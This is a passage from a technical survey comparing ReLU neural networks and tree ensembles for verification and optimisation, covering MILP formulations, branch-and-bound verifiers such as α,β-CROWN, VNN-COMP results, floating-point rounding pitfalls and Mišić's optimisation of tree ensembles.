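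This method gives the exact maximum on small networks. To check the formula for networks built from 3-SAT, Soltanalian generated 18 random 3-SAT instances with 4 to 7 variables and counted the false clauses under every assignment. Soltanalian then used a MILP to maximise the corresponding networks, which had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The two results never differed by more than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

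Solving an LP for every case is slow, and LP solvers make little use of graphics processors. Linear bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which run fast on these processors, but the basic version leaves out the inequality that defines a case. β-CROWN, published in 2021, adds that inequality to the bound computation with a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose a case requires a unit with weighted sum z to be active, so z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, adding βz to an upper bound on the output keeps it valid, because βz is never negative in this case. If the case requires the unit to be inactive, one subtracts βz instead. For example, let the output be at most 2x₂ − x₁ on the unit square, in a case where a unit with z = x₁ − x₂ is active. Ignoring the condition gives a bound of 2, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a point that doesn't belong to the case. With β = 1 the bound becomes

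2x₂ − x₁ + (x₁ − x₂) = x₂ ≤ 1.

The verifier improves the multipliers β and the slopes α of the lower lines by following the gradient of the bound. Every choice of β ≥ 0 and α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. The best choice gives the same bound as the triangle LP for the same L and U. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines this search with several later methods. One adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several units and that every true solution satisfies. These can overcome the convex relaxation barrier because they constrain units jointly. BICCOS derives them from cases the search has already closed. If a combination of active and inactive units cannot violate the condition, an inequality can exclude that combination from the rest of the search. If only some of the splits were needed to close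 the case, the inequality can leave out the others and exclude more combinations. For smaller networks, the tool passes its bounds to a MILP solver.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's description of another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away the parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and tightens L and U on the rest. The team reports that this more than halved the total running time on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

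NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses techniques from SAT solvers. It treats "this unit is active" as a true/false variable and uses bounds to check whether the choices made so far are compatible with a violation. When they aren't, it records the conflicting choices as a new clause, so the search doesn't refute the same combination again in another branch. This is an example of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a SAT solver chooses truth values and a second procedure checks whether they are numerically consistent.

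### Results of the verification competition

In VNN-COMP 2025, seven tools ran on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries, 2,575, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. α,β-CROWN had also won the award for the highest score in 2021, and it won again in 2026.

The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries on 467 networks. The organisers usually allow about six hours per benchmark, divided among its queries. The table gives each tool's share of the regular queries.

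| Tool | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs a gradient attack and then linear bound propagation, with no branching. It shows how many queries don't need an exact search.

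Nearly a third of the queries come from one benchmark, SafeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 SafeNLP queries and 90.9 per cent of the rest. The next table compares it with SuperSimple on some of the benchmarks. Where the organisers report only a total time budget, the time limit listed is the average per query.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
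|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 49.5% |
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% | 76.2% |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 100% | 0% |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 88.5% | 17.5% |
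| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 100% | 0% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to vary. The lattice networks can also be very large, but they have only two inputs. This fits the theory, in which the number of pieces grows with the number of inputs that can vary.

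How many units are unstable also matters. A benchmark called ReluSplitter takes an existing network and rewrites it so that more units are unstable but every output stays the same. One way to do this is to replace a unit that is always active, and so outputs z, by

c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z),

where c is any number inside the range of z. This expression equals z, but both of its units are unstable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, PyRAT 78.3 per cent and SuperSimple 43.3 per cent.

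Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks. Half the formulas are satisfiable, and they have up to 100 variables, with five clauses per variable. The largest possible network has 700 hidden units in one layer, which gives 2⁷⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. Four tools solved all 100 queries in the time available. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern SAT solvers too, so the result doesn't conflict with NP-hardness.

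The shares in both tables depend on how the organisers and participants chose the queries. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that plain bound propagation could verify, so SuperSimple proved none of the remaining queries safe and solved only some of the unsafe ones. Ladner and colleagues describe an experiment that better represents an unfiltered workload. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that makes verification easier and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5 per cent.

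The verifier timed out on 1.3 to 14.3 per cent of images, depending on the network. The highest rate was for a wide network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, where each pixel could change by 2/255. For a narrower network with the same perturbation size, the rate was 6.6 per cent. The wide network classified more unperturbed images correctly, 85.4 against 83.5 per cent, but the verifier certified only 60.3 per cent of its images, against 66.0 per cent for the narrower one. Since timeouts count as failures here, the certified share may understate how robust the wide network is.

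### Exact search for ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP for ensembles has a 0/1 variable for every distinct comparison in the model and a variable between 0 and 1 for every leaf. The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1. At every inner node, the variables for leaves on the left can be positive only if the comparison is true, and those for leaves on the right only if it is false. Further constraints keep comparisons on the same input consistent, so that x₁ ≤ 1 implies x₁ ≤ 2. Once the comparisons are fixed, only one leaf variable in each tree can be positive, and it must equal 1, so the leaf variables don't have to be restricted to whole numbers. The triangle ensemble needs three 0/1 variables, one per input, because its trees share thresholds.

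This encoding doesn't need big-M constants, but its LP relaxation is loose, as the earlier experiments showed, so the solver relies heavily on splitting. Chen and colleagues tested the MILP on a 200-tree MNIST model trained to resist attacks, and it took around ten minutes per image. Their merging method took 12.6 seconds per image and proved that 78 per cent of the test images keep their correct label when every pixel may change by up to 0.2.

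Other groups, including Gil Einziger and colleagues in 2019, encoded ensembles for SMT solvers. The solver assigns truth values to the comparisons and checks whether some input satisfies them and gives the forbidden output. Checking that such an input exists is easy for trees, because it is enough to check the comparisons in pairs. Checking the output is harder, because it depends on the sum over the trees, and a solver may have to choose many leaves before it can determine whether the total can still pass the limit.

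Veritas, the best-first search described earlier, uses neither kind of general-purpose solver. Devos and colleagues prove that it is exact if it runs to the end. The score of a partial leaf tuple is never below the output of any complete tuple that extends it, and the score of a complete tuple is its actual output. So once the highest-scoring tuple is complete, the search cannot find a better one.

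Veritas can multiply its estimate for the remaining trees by a factor ε between 0 and 1. The first complete tuple it finds may then not be the best, but if that tuple's output is v, the true maximum is at most v/ε. With ε = 0.8 and v = 4, for example, the maximum is at most 5. This guarantee requires that the leaf values chosen so far never have a negative sum, which adding a constant to every tree can ensure. After finding this tuple, Veritas raises ε step by step and reuses its list of partial tuples each time.

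Veritas also handles questions about two inputs, such as how much the score can differ between two people who differ only in race. It searches for inputs x and x′ that maximise f(x) − f(x′) under the given conditions, alternating between adding a leaf for x and adding one for x′, so it chooses 2K leaves instead of K. In the two-tree example from the introduction, changing only x₂ can change the score by at most 2, while changing only x₁ can change it by 3.

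In 2025 Arhaan Ahmad and colleagues encoded similar two-input questions for boosted trees as linear inequalities over 0/1 variables and used a solver specialised in such constraints. The same year, Zhao and colleagues measured how common fairness violations are, not only whether any exist.

Network verifiers have also begun to handle queries of this kind. A new file format in the 2026 competition allows conditions that involve several copies of a network. Five tools entered a new benchmark of 50 queries about whether an ACAS Xu network violates a monotonicity condition, and four of them found violations in every case.

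### Comparing times across experiments

We can't tell from these results whether networks or ensembles are easier to verify, because the competition covers only networks and most published times for ensembles come from experiments that differ from it in several ways.

The experiments often measure different things. Chen and colleagues measure the time to find r\* or a lower bound on it, which can take ten or more verification queries, while the competition times a single query at a fixed radius. A query's difficulty also depends on its radius. The hard queries are near r\*, because a simple bound is usually enough to prove safety far below it, and an attack usually finds a violation quickly far above it. The value of r\* can be many times larger for a model trained to resist attacks.

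Hardware also differs, since most of the leading network tools in 2026 ran on a machine with a graphics processor and 32 virtual processor cores, while MILP solvers for ensembles mainly use ordinary processors. ReluSplitter also shows that two networks that compute the same function can take very different times to verify, so a solver's time depends partly on how the function is represented.

A fair test would train a network and an ensemble to similar accuracy on the same data, use the same inputs and perturbations for both, and give the best verifier for each the same time or hardware budget. It would also have to report each model's robustness. If the ensemble's r\* were much smaller, for example, its queries at a fixed radius could be easy simply because attacks succeed immediately.

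### Real numbers and floating-point programs

Most proofs about networks assume exact real arithmetic, but the program that runs the network rounds after almost every operation. Single-precision numbers, the usual format, have 24 binary digits, so they include 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. Consider the small network

f(x) = max(0, x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴.

For x = 1, the exact output is 1, but in single precision x + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴ and the program outputs 0. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would correctly prove that f(x) ≥ 1 for every x between 1 and 2, but the program violates this bound at x = 1.

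In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited this gap by building networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a leading MILP-based verifier computed. They also hid a backdoor in a network so that the verifier missed it. Adding a tiny perturbation to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected that similar attacks would be possible. In the same year, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that the problem can also affect ordinary trained networks. They found inputs to one such network that a complete verifier had ruled out.

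Rounding also affected the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so it might violate a condition on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of 10⁻⁶ in the condition. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's count of correct "safe" answers fell from 1,382 to 1,370, presumably because some of those answers now conflicted with an accepted counterexample. SobolBox's count fell from 1,122 to 740. That tool samples inputs and can answer "safe" without a proof, as its developer acknowledges.

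The stricter 2026 rules removed some of these conflicts, but rounding remains a problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference program used to check counterexamples also rounds, so its answer can differ from the exact one when an input lies very close to the boundary.

Rounding errors can arise in the verifier as it computes its bounds and in the network's own program as it runs. Proofs like those of Isac and colleagues address the verifier's errors, because a small, simple program can check the proofs in exact arithmetic. But these proofs are still about the network over the real numbers, so they don't cover rounding in the network's program. To cover that, one can bound the program's total rounding error and prove the condition with at least that much to spare. PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards to stay correct in floating-point arithmetic, but its developers promise this only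 for calculations on ordinary processors.

Rounding causes far less trouble for trees. Comparing an input with a threshold is exact when both are stored in the same format. The real-valued analysis also can't find a box that contains no input the program could receive. With comparisons of the form x ≤ η, a box includes the right end of each interval, and that end is a threshold in the model and hence a number that the program can store. (If there is no right end, any large enough number will do.)

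Summing over the trees involves rounding. With 100 trees and leaf values between −1 and 1, single precision can shift the total by up to about 0.0006. But a leaf tuple fixes the K numbers that the program adds, so a verifier can get exactly the program's output by adding them in the same order. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the verifier can also get a valid upper bound on the program's output by replacing each leaf value with the largest one its tree can reach and adding in the program's order.

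The same reasoning works for interval arithmetic on a network, as long as the verifier repeats the program's operations in the same order. It doesn't work for tighter relaxations, because they let terms from different layers cancel. In the example above, cancelling 2²⁴ gives f(x) = x, which is true over the real numbers but not for the program.

Ordinary bugs are another reason to check verifiers. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the regular track for a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate had 955 penalties, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. The 3-SAT benchmark helps expose such errors because its correct answers are known in advance. Another benchmark contains planted violations that ordinary attacks rarely find, so it is more likely to catch a tool that wrongly answers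 "safe".

For most queries, however, a "safe" answer goes unchecked unless another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of two small vision transformers, which contain nonlinear operations besides ReLUs, the tool ACT answered "safe" for all 200 queries and received full points. The next-best tool could prove only 123. Nobody found a violation, but without proofs the organisers could not independently confirm ACT's other answers. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of "safe" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

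Such proofs would be simpler for ensembles. Each case in the triangle ensemble's proof lists which inputs are low or high, and a checker only has to add three leaf values in each case and confirm that the six cases cover the box. For a network, the checker has to combine inequalities from all the layers in each case, using the multipliers described earlier.

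## Finding the input with the best output

A verifier has to account for every input in S, but someone using a trained model to choose a design needs only one good input. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) gives the examples of a hospital model that predicts how a patient will respond to a combination of drugs and doses, and a supermarket model that predicts profit from prices. In both cases, some of the inputs are decisions, and the natural choice is the decision with the highest predicted output. Engineers also train models to imitate slow simulations, then use the model instead of the simulation to search for the best design.

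The search usually covers the full range of every input rather than a small neighbourhood of one point. Most hidden units can then be either active or inactive, and most leaves are reachable, so the first bounds are loose. The inputs may also have to satisfy joint constraints. For example, the proportions of the ingredients in a concrete mix must add up to 100 per cent. S is then a polyhedron instead of a box.

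A good solution is useful even without a proof that it is the best. Solvers report the gap between the best output found so far and the upper bound from their relaxation, often as a percentage of the upper bound. If the gap is 2 per cent and the output is positive, no input can give an output more than about 2 per cent higher than the best found. With the same two bounds, a verifier would have to return "unknown" if its cut-off lay between them.

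### An integer program for tree ensembles

Mišić's proof that maximising an ensemble is NP-hard starts from Vertex Cover instead of Max-Cut. The task is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph with n nodes. Each node i has an input, and xᵢ > ½ means that the set contains the node. The ensemble has one tree for every node and one for every edge:

- The tree for node i returns −1 if xᵢ > ½, and 0 otherwise.
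- The tree for edge {i, j} returns −(n + 1) if both inputs are at most ½, and 0 otherwise.

If the chosen nodes touch every edge, the output is minus the number of chosen nodes. A set that misses an edge gives at most −(n + 1), which is less than the −n from choosing every node. The maximum is therefore minus the size of the smallest cover. For the triangle graph, (1, 1, 0) gives the maximum of −2, while (1, 0, 0) misses the edge {2, 3} and gives −1 − 4 = −5.

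To solve the problem in practice, Mišić writes it as a MILP that closely resembles the one Kantchelian and colleagues used for attacks. Let ηⱼ₁ < ηⱼ₂ < … be all the thresholds for input j, and let vₖᵢ be the value of leaf i in tree k. The program has two sets of variables:

- cⱼᵣ is 1 if xⱼ ≤ ηⱼᵣ, and 0 otherwise.
- qₖᵢ is 1 if the input reaches leaf i of tree k, and 0 otherwise.

It maximises Σₖ Σᵢ vₖᵢqₖᵢ under these conditions:

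1. In every tree, the leaf variables add up to 1.
2. At every node that compares xⱼ with ηⱼᵣ, the variables of the leaves on the left add up to at most cⱼᵣ.
3. At the same node, the variables of the leaves on the right add up to at most 1 − cⱼᵣ.
4. For each input, cⱼᵣ ≤ cⱼ₍ᵣ₊₁₎.
5. Every cⱼᵣ is 0 or 1, and every qₖᵢ is at least 0.

The program's variables represent the result of each comparison rather than the exact inputs, because the output depends only on these results. An input with unordered categories gets one 0/1 variable per category, and exactly one of these variables must be 1.

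In the two-tree example from the introduction, condition 4 rules out the invalid leaf tuple whose sum is 5. The program's maximum is 4, the true maximum, even if the comparison variables can be fractions.

Mišić compared this program with a textbook formulation that omits condition 1 and limits each leaf variable separately by each comparison on the leaf's path. The LP relaxation of that formulation can set every comparison and all the leaves of a tree to ½ at once. On random forests that predict wine quality, the relaxation's bound was more than 100 times the true maximum, while the LP bound of Mišić's program was at most 4.5 per cent too high.

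### Leaving out most of the constraints

Conditions 2 and 3 apply to every node of every tree, which can mean hundreds of thousands of inequalities. Keeping them only for nodes in the top D levels of each tree makes the program smaller. Below those levels, the solution can use the best leaf regardless of the comparisons, so the program's maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. This bound never gets worse as D grows. Running the full ensemble on the solution gives a lower bound.

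Mišić also bounds in advance the error that truncation can cause. The bound uses, for each tree, the largest difference between two leaf values on the same side of a node at level D. The sum of these differences over all trees is the most by which the upper bound can exceed the solution's true output. In the two-tree example with D = 1, truncation removes only the comparison of x₂ with 1, which decides between the leaves −1 and 1. The truncated program still finds a maximum of 4, with x₁ > 2, but leaves x₂ open. The two leaves differ by 2, so the true output is guaranteed to be at least 4 − 2 = 2. It is 2 if x₂ ≤ 1 and 4 otherwise. On forests of 100 trees, the solutions were practically optimal with 15 of 26 levels for the wine data and 9 of 24 for data on the strength of concrete.

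The other approach, constraint generation, starts with few of these inequalities and adds more when a solution violates them. Whenever the solver produces a value for every comparison, a routine follows those comparisons down each tree to a leaf. At each node on the way, every leaf on the branch not taken must have q = 0, and if one does not, the routine adds the violated inequality. Checking one path per tree is enough, because every other leaf is on the branch not taken at exactly one node of the path.

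Mišić tested the method on forests of 500 trees, using a 2013 laptop and the commercial solver Gurobi:

| Predicted quantity | Inputs | 0/1 variables | Leaves | LP bound too high by | Full program | Constraint generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 11 | 3,981 | 162,936 | 4.5% | 1,160 s | 788 s |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 13,988 | 145,262 | 2.2% | 847 s | 32 s |
| Solubility | 228 | 9,646 | 159,639 | 0.0% | 178 s | 14 s |
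| Permeability | 1,069 | 2,138 | 30,443 | 0.0% | 2.7 s | 0.7 s |

The two forests with the most inputs were the easiest, although the worst-case bounds grow with the number of inputs. The tightness of the LP seems to matter more. The LP was much tighter here than in the robustness experiments of Chen and colleagues, probably because a robustness LP minimises the change to the input, and crossing thresholds only partway can make that change smaller. When maximising over the whole space, the objective includes only the output, not the size of the change.

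A larger test used 15 data sets from the drug company Merck, in which the inputs describe the substructures of a molecule and the output is a measure of its activity. Each forest had 100 trees, between 4,306 and 9,491 inputs, and up to 1.3 million leaves. Constraint generation found a proven optimum for 13 of the 15 within two hours, including ten within one hour. The optimality gaps on the other two were 0.27 and 2.15 per cent. Mišić also tried a local search that improves one input at a time from ten random starting points, but its best solutions were 5 to 26 per cent worse.

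### Ensembles for which the LP is exact

If every corner of an LP relaxation has whole numbers where the MILP requires them, an LP solver finds the exact optimum without any branching. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, give such a formulation for a single tree. It uses the inputs themselves and one variable qᵢ per leaf. If the box of leaf i runs from lᵢⱼ to uᵢⱼ in input j, the program requires

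Σᵢ lᵢⱼqᵢ ≤ xⱼ ≤ Σᵢ uᵢⱼqᵢ

for every input j, with the qᵢ at least 0 and adding up to 1. This is exact for one tree with any number of inputs.

Adding a second tree can make the LP inexact. Suppose x runs from 0 to 3. One tree returns 1 up to x = 1 and 4 above that, and the other returns 2 up to x = 2 and 3 above that. At x = 1, the LP can place the first tree entirely in its upper leaf and split the second equally between its two leaves, for a total of 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. Averaging the ensemble's true outputs over inputs with a mean of 1 gives at most 6. Adding constraints that link the inputs can also make the LP inexact, even with one tree.

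For ensembles with a single input, Biggs and Perakis make Mišić's program exact by strengthening conditions 2 and 3. Take a tree that compares x with 5 and then, on the left, with 2. Mišić's program has separate inequalities for the two nodes, so when both comparison variables are ½, the tree can take half of the leaf for 2 < x ≤ 5 and half of the leaf for x > 5. The strengthened conditions use the fact that x ≤ 2 rules out both leaves, so the two leaf variables can add up to at most 1 − c, where c is the variable for x ≤ 2. The mixture violates this inequality because its leaf variables add up to 1 and c = ½.

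The simpler algorithms described earlier already handle both cases. The formulations are useful because a solver can apply them to larger ensembles, where the LP is no longer exact but may give a better bound. On forests of 16 trees with about 2,900 leaves each and one to five inputs, the single-tree formulation took 103 seconds on average, while Mišić's took at least 1,111 seconds and did not finish within half an hour in 42 per cent of runs. On the wine and concrete data, the single-tree formulation did best with few inputs or few trees, and Mišić's could be faster with many inputs. The strengthened inequalities gave tighter LP bounds but made the full search slower, perhaps because each contains so many variables.

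### A stronger program for each ReLU

For networks, the standard MILP is the big-M encoding from the previous section, with the network's output as the quantity to maximise. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show its weakness on one unit with two inputs between 0 and 1:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

The weighted sum lies between L = −1.5 and U = 0.5, so the big-M encoding is

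- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5;
- h ≤ 0.5a;
- h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5a,

where a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. At x = (1, 0) the unit outputs 0. But with a = ½, the LP relaxation allows h = ¼, since both upper limits then equal ¼.

The stronger formulation adds two inequalities:

h ≤ x₁ − 0.5a and h ≤ x₂ − 0.5a.

The second inequality is valid because an active unit outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which is at most x₂ − 0.5, and an inactive unit outputs 0, which is at most x₂. At (1, 0) with a = ½ it requires h ≤ −¼, so it cuts off the false solution. Adding it to h ≤ 0.5a eliminates a and gives h ≤ ½x₂. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues later used inequalities of this kind to get past the convex relaxation barrier.

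Each upper limit on h keeps some inputs as variables and replaces the others with their most favourable values. A unit with d inputs can therefore have 2ᵈ such limits, or four in the example. Anderson and colleagues prove that these limits together make the LP exact for one unit whose inputs range over a box. An older exact formulation doesn't need all these limits, but it gives every unit its own copy of its inputs. A layer of 500 units that receives 500 values then needs about 250,000 continuous variables instead of 500.

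The improvement can be large. If a unit sums 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the true output is 0 but the big-M relaxation allows an output of 50. In experiments on verifying digit classifiers, adding a few rounds of inequalities sped up Gurobi by orders of magnitude. But as with trees, a program that is exact for each individual unit is usually not exact for the whole network.

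### Walking from one piece to the next

Since a good input is useful without a proof, one can also skip the upper bound and search directly. For a network, an LP finds the best point of a piece and shows in which direction the output rises. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, turn this into a local search:

1. Run the network on the current input and record its activation pattern.
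2. Solve the LP that maximises the output over the piece with this pattern.
3. If the output has improved, continue a little further in the same direction, into the next piece, and move any input that has left its allowed range back inside. Then return to step 1.
4. Otherwise stop.

To find starting points, the method solves the LP relaxation of the whole network. It then forces randomly chosen units to switch between active and inactive, one after another, and starts a new walk from each solution.

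The walk can stop at a local maximum that is below the overall maximum. In the six-node clique network from earlier, the input (2, 8, 13) has output 4 and every small move lowers the output, but the maximum is 6. The approximation results imply that no fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum on every network.

Tong and colleagues compared the walk with Gurobi on networks with random weights, up to three hidden layers of 100 or 500 units, and 10 to 1,000 inputs. After an hour, the walk's best output was at least 1 per cent higher than Gurobi's in 55 per cent of cases, and Gurobi's was at least 1 per cent higher in 12 per cent. On the largest networks, Gurobi sometimes found no solution, although running the network on any allowed input would have given one. An earlier local search by Georgia Perakis and Asterios Tsiourvas solves a small MILP at each step to compare neighbouring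 pieces. With 100 inputs and one layer of 500 units, it completed an average of 4.4 searches per hour, while the walk completed 80. Tong and colleagues also used the methods to search for adversarial changes to 50 digit images, on a trained network with two layers of 500 units. The walk did better on 68 per cent of the images and Gurobi on 30 per cent.

This search has no direct counterpart for ensembles with constant leaves. On the linear piece containing the input (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the triangle graph's Max-Cut network outputs 2(x₃ − x₁), which is 0.4 at that input. A single LP moves x₁ to 0 and x₃ to 1, which gives the maximum output of 2. The Max-Cut ensemble for the same graph outputs 0 throughout the box where all inputs are at most ½, so every point of the box is an optimal solution of the LP, and the LP gives no direction for leaving it. A search has to try the neighbouring boxes instead,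 by changing one input, as Mišić's local search does, or one leaf, as in the attack of Zhang and colleagues. In this example, raising any one input above ½ is enough to reach the maximum.

### Both models in the same problems

Turner, Chmiela and colleagues (2023), in *PySCIPOpt-ML*, put both kinds of model into the same planning problems and solved them with SCIP, an open-source MILP solver. The networks had layers of 16 units, and the boosted trees had a depth of at most 5. Starting small, they added layers or trees until the solver needed more than 30 minutes, and stopped at 15. The table gives the largest size solved, where 0 means that the solver failed on the smallest size:

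| Problem | Models per problem | Network layers | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a car that sells well | 3 | 5 | 15 or more |
| Plan housing in a city | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Blend wines | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Treat drinking water | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| Plan a palatable diet | 1 | 14 (unreliable) | 15 or more |
| Plant trees that survive | 100 | 2 (unreliable) | 0 |

The two results marked unreliable come from networks that collapsed during training and predicted nearly the same output for every input. In three of the other four problems, the solver could handle more trees than layers, and the reverse was true in the fourth.

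Models of these sizes need different numbers of binary variables. A layer of 16 units needs at most 16, while a tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves, and this formulation uses one variable for each leaf. In the car problem, the solver therefore handled up to 480 binary variables per ensemble but only 80 per network. The number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. So is the number of models, since the water problem with 50 networks was easier than the housing problem with 25.

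The encoding also affects how many layers the network can have. For the car problem, the big-M encoding allowed five, but an alternative allowed only two. The alternative writes h = z + s, where h and s are at least 0 and at most one of them is positive. It needs no bounds on z, but the LP relaxation ignores the condition that h and s can't both be positive, so the solver has to enforce it by branching. The alternative does avoid a numerical error that the big-M encoding can cause when the bounds are wide. With L = −10⁹ and U = 10⁹, a solver that treats a = 0.000001 as 0 can accept an output of 1,000 from a unit whose true output is 0.

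A study of radiotherapy planning, *Comparing local and global optimization reveals untapped hybrid potentials* (2026), found that neural networks made exact optimisation much slower than simpler models did, because each ReLU adds a 0/1 variable. A local optimiser without such variables slowed down far less. For one head-and-neck plan, in which a single decision tree predicted the risk of side effects, the MILP took 11,078 seconds (about three hours). Using the local optimiser's solution to simplify the tree cut its 0/1 variables from five to one and closed the remaining gap of 0.02 per cent, but the run took longer, at 12,619 seconds, so the tree was probably not what made this problem slow.

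None of these comparisons controls for accuracy. Fifteen small trees may predict car sales better or worse than a network with five layers of 16 units, and a model that is easy to optimise is of little use if it predicts badly. Sometimes a smaller model is much faster to optimise and only slightly less accurate. When Mišić used forests to predict a supermarket's revenue from one brand of orange juice, going from 500 trees to 50 lowered the share of variance explained on new data only from 77.8 to 76.6 per cent. On the wine data, the same reduction cut the time to find the optimum from 1,160 seconds to 18.5.

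### How good the best input really is

A model that is accurate on average can still mislead an optimiser, because the optimiser looks for inputs with high predictions, and these include inputs whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 designs are all worth 10, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest prediction will average about 12.5. The design with that prediction is still worth 10, even if a solver proves that the prediction is the model's maximum. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

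*Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* (Wang, Lozano and colleagues, 2021) points out that the errors tend to be largest where the training data are sparse. One remedy is to allow only inputs that are close to the training data or are mixtures of training points. Another is to subtract a penalty for distance from the data. Wang and colleagues instead average several networks trained on different samples of the data, so that the networks' errors partly cancel. On four test functions with known values, this gave better and more stable solutions than a single network. Averaging makes the MILP larger, however, because every network adds its own hidden units.

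A leaf in a random forest usually holds the average of some training outcomes, so the forest can never predict more than the best outcome in its data. A ReLU network continues along its last linear piece outside the range of the data, and its predictions can grow without limit. Boosted trees add their outputs together, so their prediction can exceed every training outcome, but it still has a fixed maximum.

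Mišić's study of orange juice prices in 83 shops illustrates the value of such a limit, although it compares forests with regression models rather than networks. The regressions predict the logarithm of sales, so they too can extrapolate without limit. At each model's optimal prices, the forests predicted a profit of just under $300,000, while the two regressions predicted almost $900,000 and over $1.2 million on average. One regression predicted over $21 million for a single shop. The regressions' figures came from setting nearly every price to the lowest or highest value allowed. The forests' recommendations were less extreme but still untested, since for every shop the recommended prices for the eleven brands differed from any combination in the data by at least $3.64 in total.

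In a forest, the distance between a solution and the training data can be measured by proximity, the share of trees in which two inputs reach the same leaf. For a fixed training point, proximity is a linear function of the leaf variables qₖᵢ, so a MILP can limit it with one inequality. In the drug study, Mišić used such limits to find new kinds of molecule. On one data set, the best solution shared a leaf with some known molecule in 71 of 100 trees. Allowing at most one shared leaf with any known molecule lowered the predicted activity by only about 7 per cent. This small drop could mean that new kinds of molecule can be nearly as active, or that the training data contain little evidence about them. The program doesn't check whether a molecule with the chosen features can exist.

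Even an accurate model may not predict what happens when someone sets the inputs on purpose. If a shop has always raised its prices before holidays, its data will show high prices together with high sales. A model trained on that data can predict those sales correctly and still be wrong about the effect of raising prices in an ordinary week. Mišić notes this problem but does not address it, and it affects networks just as much as tree ensembles.

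Optimising a tree ensemble also leaves a choice of inputs, because every point in a box, such as x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 1 in the two-tree example, gives the same output. A planner can pick the cheapest of these inputs, or the one closest to the training data. A point well inside the box is safer than one near its edge. At (2.001, 1.001), for example, lowering x₁ by 0.001 reduces the output from 4 to 1.

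Turner and colleagues' tree formulation lets an input exactly on a threshold count as being on either side, unless the user sets a margin. A solver could therefore return (2, 1) with a claimed output of 4, although the ensemble outputs −1 there. A margin prevents this but also excludes the inputs close to each threshold. Mišić's program avoids the problem by deciding only the result of each comparison, leaving the user to choose the input values afterwards.

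A ReLU network usually has a single best input, at a corner of one of its linear pieces. Because the output is continuous, a small error in carrying out the design worsens the output only slightly if the slopes are moderate.

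## Restricted and hybrid models

ReLU networks and tree ensembles differ in the shape of their pieces, the values on those pieces and how they combine their parts. We can study models that lack one of these features, or that mix features of both kinds of model, to find out which features make the three tasks hard. Some restrictions make verification fast, and researchers have trained models to satisfy them.

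### Trees with a single split

A stump is a decision tree with one comparison and two leaves. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, give a fast exact method for ensembles of stumps. Each stump looks at only one input, so we can group the stumps by input and write the score as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

where every gⱼ is a step function. If S is a box, each input can take any value in its range whatever the others do. The maximum of the sum is then the sum of the separate maxima, and sorting the thresholds for each input is enough to find them. This takes O(K log K) time for K stumps.

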